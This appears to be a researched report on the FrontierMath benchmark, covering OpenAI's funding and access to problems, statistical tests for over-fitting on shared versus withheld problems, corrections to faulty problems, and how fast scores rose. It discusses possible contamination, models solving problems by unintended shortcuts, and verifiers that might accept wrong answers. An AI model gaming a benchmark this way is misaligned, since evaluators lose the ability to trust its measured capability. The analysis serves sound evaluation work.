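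Judging by Epoch AI's accounts, OpenAI probably paid less than $3.5 million for all 350 problems. Epoch raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025, 40% more than the year before, so it raised about $7.4 million in 2024. Subtracting the donations that Epoch lists with amounts leaves about $3 million for 2024 and $0.3 million for 2025. That remainder must include OpenAI's two commissions, fees from other clients such as Google DeepMind and xAI, and many small gifts. The estimate could be wrong if Epoch counts some grants in a different year from the one it lists.

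Coefficient Giving also funded work on FrontierMath, giving Epoch $70,000 in March 2025 for "FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements". Epoch does not specify what the improvements were, or whether any of the money went towards a holdout.

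## What the held-out problems have shown, July 2025 to late 2026

Epoch has published scores for three OpenAI models on the 28 private Tier 4 problems it shared with OpenAI and the 20 it withheld. All three models scored higher on the withheld problems, whereas over-fitting would have produced higher scores on the shared ones.

### Shared and withheld problems compared

The first model was GPT-5 Pro, which Epoch AI ran twice on the private set in autumn 2025. It solved eight problems at least once, five of them withheld. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems in January 2026, 10 of them withheld. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 18, 11 of them withheld. Epoch AI also compared that model's results on Tiers 1–3, where, unlike on Tier 4, it did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had.

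| Model | Problems | Solved, shared | Solved, withheld | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | about 123 of 237 (52%) | about 22 of 53 (42%) | 0.2 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, a standard way of comparing two small groups. Take GPT-5.2 Pro, and suppose that the two groups were equally hard and that access made no difference. Its 15 successes would then fall at random among the 48 problems. The chance that exactly k of them fell among the 20 withheld problems would be

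P(k) = C(20, k) × C(28, 15 − k) / C(48, 15)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. On average about six would fall there. The formula gives a chance of 1.7% for ten, and 2.0% for ten or more. A two-sided test also counts results at the other end that are at least as unlikely, in this case two or fewer, which add 0.7%. The p-value is therefore 0.027. The same calculation gives 0.068 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

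GPT-5.2 Pro's gap is statistically significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, while GPT-5.4 Pro's is not. This difference matters little, because GPT-5.2 Pro's p-value would have been 0.06 if it had solved one fewer withheld problem. The three Tier 4 results are also not independent, because successive models tend to solve the same problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that earlier models had solved between them.

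Having the problems should not make a company's models worse at them, so the likely explanations for the lower score on the shared problems are luck and a difference in difficulty. If the withheld problems are easier, that difference could hide a benefit from access. For example, if GPT-5.2 Pro would have solved 10% of the shared problems without access and 50% of the withheld ones, access could have raised its score on the shared problems to 18%, which would match Epoch's results. Epoch correctly concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", but its results do not rule over-fitting out.

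Scores for other companies' models would show whether the withheld problems are easier than the others. Epoch tested models from Google and xAI alongside GPT-5 Pro, but its announcement and the two later ones report results on the withheld problems separately only for OpenAI's models.

The low scores on the shared problems are more informative than the gap. OpenAI has full solutions to all 28, and a model that had memorised them would have solved nearly all of the problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved five and GPT-5.4 Pro solved seven. That is good evidence against memorisation, the crudest kind of contamination, even if the two groups differ in difficulty. In one small test on new material, Joel Hass, who works on low-dimensional topology, suggested a harder version of a problem of his that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved, and the model solved that too. Neither result is much evidence for or against subtler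 benefits, such as using the shared problems to choose between trial versions of a model.

### How large an advantage the test could detect

This test would probably miss a modest benefit from access. If a model solved 12 of the 28 shared problems and 4 of the 20 withheld ones, its scores would be 43% and 20%, but the p-value would be 0.13. With the same total of 16 solved, the p-value would fall below 0.05, to 0.03, only once the split reached 13 and 3, or 46% and 15%, a gap of 31 percentage points.

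Luck can also hide a real advantage. If access added 30 points, the test would miss it about half the time. The advantage would have to be about 40 points for Epoch to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Tiers 1–3 allow a more sensitive comparison because they contain many more problems. For a model that solves half of them, a gap of about 15 points would be statistically significant. GPT-5.4 Pro's gap was 10 points in the direction over-fitting would produce, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. OpenAI has the statements of all the problems in both groups, so this comparison can measure only the benefit of having the solutions.

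### The errors in the problems

All of these results come from version 1 of the benchmark, which contained many faulty problems. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed two in Tier 4, one with a grading error and one with an error in the problem statement. Because of the grading error, GPT-5 Pro had been denied credit for a problem, so the count of eight in the comparison above is probably one too low. On 11 May Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged "fatal errors" in about a third of all the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were right.

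On 12 June, Epoch AI released version 2 and addressed errors in 147 of the 350 problems. It corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven others.

OpenAI found more errors than expected in the problems while testing its models, according to henry's article *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI then began what the article calls an independent audit, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspect problems, and mathematicians checked the results one by one. Epoch lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026 among its engagements with OpenAI, without a price or a description of the work. The name and year fit the review that led to version 2, so OpenAI probably paid for at least some of that review.

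If so, OpenAI helped pay for corrections that raised its own models' scores. The corrections also raised other companies' scores, and an Anthropic model led the corrected benchmark on the day it was released.

In an ordinary test the solutions stay with Epoch, but a model checking a problem for errors, as GPT-5.5 did, would normally need to read the solution too. If Epoch screened the held-out problems this way, their solutions may have passed through OpenAI's and Anthropic's computers for the first time. Epoch may well have had an agreement that neither company would store them, but it does not mention one in its notes on version 2.

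### Whether errors could explain the gap

A model that solves a faulty problem correctly will usually get no credit, because its answer does not match the incorrect answer on file. If most of the faulty problems were among the 28 shared problems, that group would have looked harder than it was.

Epoch has not published how the errors were distributed. They may account for some of the gap between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores on the shared and withheld problems, but they are very unlikely to account for all of it. The following estimates assume that all 19 faulty problems were in the private set and that the model got no credit for any of them. An even spread would put about 11 errors among the shared problems and 8 among the withheld ones. The model would then have solved 5 of 17 sound shared problems and 10 of 12 sound withheld ones, and the gap would grow from 32 points to 54. If 15 errors were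 in the shared group and 4 in the withheld group, the scores would be 5 of 13 and 10 of 16, a gap of 24 points. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about one time in 50. For the gap to nearly vanish, 18 of the 19 errors would have to be in the shared group.

Faulty problems also offer a way to look for memorisation, because a model that has learned the answer on file will repeat its mistake, while one that works the problem out will get the true answer. In January, Epoch found an error in the wording of one of its published examples. Several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as worded, even though the intended answer was public. Epoch could search its old test records for the reverse, where an OpenAI model gave the wrong answer on file to a faulty shared problem. A few such matches would be stronger evidence of memorisation than any gap in scores between groups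 of 28 and 20 problems.

The obvious next check would be to compare version 2 scores on the shared and withheld problems. As of 17 November 2026, Epoch AI's page for the benchmark gave neither these separate scores nor the new size of each group. The private set shrank from 48 problems to 41, so between 13 and 20 of the withheld problems remain.

### From 5% to saturation

When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Together, the models Epoch had tested had solved only three problems, and according to henry, those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not fully justified. Scores then rose quickly.

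| Date | System | Developer | Tier 4 score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | | about 5% | 1 |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 13% | 1 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 19% | 1 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 31% | 1 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 38% | 1 |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | Google | 48% | 1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 88% | 2 |
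| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 97.6% | 2 |

Some of the rise came from changes to the test. In November 2025 Epoch let models use ten times as much text on each problem, because more and more of them were reaching the limit. The corrections in June 2026 mattered more. Epoch had published only two Tier 4 problems, so at least 17 of the 19 faulty ones were in the private set. If no model could score on those, the highest possible score on version 1 was about 60% to 65%. In that case, Google's 48% was about three quarters of the maximum, and the jump to 88% a month later overstates the improvement.

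OpenAI's access to the problems may have helped it, but Google and Anthropic took the lead without such access. Google's system, a set of AI agents that work on a problem together, set a new record without its developers having seen any private problem. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves, and that the developers could not watch. Google DeepMind was Epoch's client for this test, and its system had no limit on computing, unlike most models in the table. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of both parts of version 2, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

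Models sometimes reached correct answers without doing the mathematics that the problem's author intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, said that models had solved two of his problems with numerical shortcuts he had not meant to allow.

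Pantone also wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved. GPT-6 Astra solved it in September 2026, this time by a method close to his own. Every problem in the tier had now been solved by at least one model, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Fourteen months earlier, Epoch had suggested that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the model's own score to 98%.

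That score matches 40 correct answers out of 41, and a single wrong answer cannot reveal a difference between the shared and withheld problems. Even if the missed problem was a withheld one, the scores on the two groups would differ by less than eight percentage points. A future model could therefore benefit a great deal from access without its Tier 4 results showing it.

The withheld problems make the score more credible. OpenAI does not have them, so a score on all 41 problems probably came from a test that Epoch ran. In that case, Astra solved at least 12 of the 13 problems (92%) that OpenAI had never received under its contract. The main doubt is whether the withheld problems were still secret by then, after more than a year of tests on developers' computers and a review that used an OpenAI model.

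On 1 September Epoch AI released a much harder test, a set of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Models must write a proof that a computer can check. Astra solved two within the standard budget of $300 a problem, and the four other models solved none. The problems are public, so no company has privileged access to them. Epoch expects contamination to become a concern only as people publish solutions.

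### The terms of Open Problems

Epoch had already made a different arrangement for FrontierMath: Open Problems, an earlier collection of unsolved mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* dates the collection's first announcement to 27 January 2026. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the pilot, and Epoch expanded the collection to 50 problems in July. Epoch alone owns the collection, whereas OpenAI owns the problems in Tiers 1–3.

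Nobody knows the answers to these problems, so Epoch cannot withhold them. Instead, it sells programs, called verifiers, that check whether a proposed answer is correct. One of the problems was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows filled with 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Such a matrix is very hard to find, but a computer can check a proposed one almost instantly.

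Any company can buy the verifiers, and the proceeds help pay the mathematicians who write the problems. OpenAI was the only buyer when the expanded collection came out in July, and Epoch AI still listed no other in early November. In practice, OpenAI is again the one AI company with special access to an Epoch benchmark, and its money again helps pay for the problems, but this time its competitors could buy the same access.

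AI companies can also have solutions checked without buying the verifiers, because Epoch AI accepts solutions by email from anyone and runs the verifier on them. In August a researcher at Anthropic, which had not bought the verifiers, reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668 and credited three people and Claude, the company's AI model.

A developer with a verifier can still use it to check thousands of attempts automatically. But a model cannot pass by remembering an answer that nobody has found, and a correct answer is a new mathematical result however much practice went into it. Epoch removes each problem once someone solves it and gives models no percentage score that could be inflated. The remaining risk is that a developer could use the verifier to find a wrong answer that it accepts. Some verifiers check for strong numerical evidence rather than a full proof, and Epoch expects to have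 to adjust them, so it counts a solution only after a mathematician confirms it.
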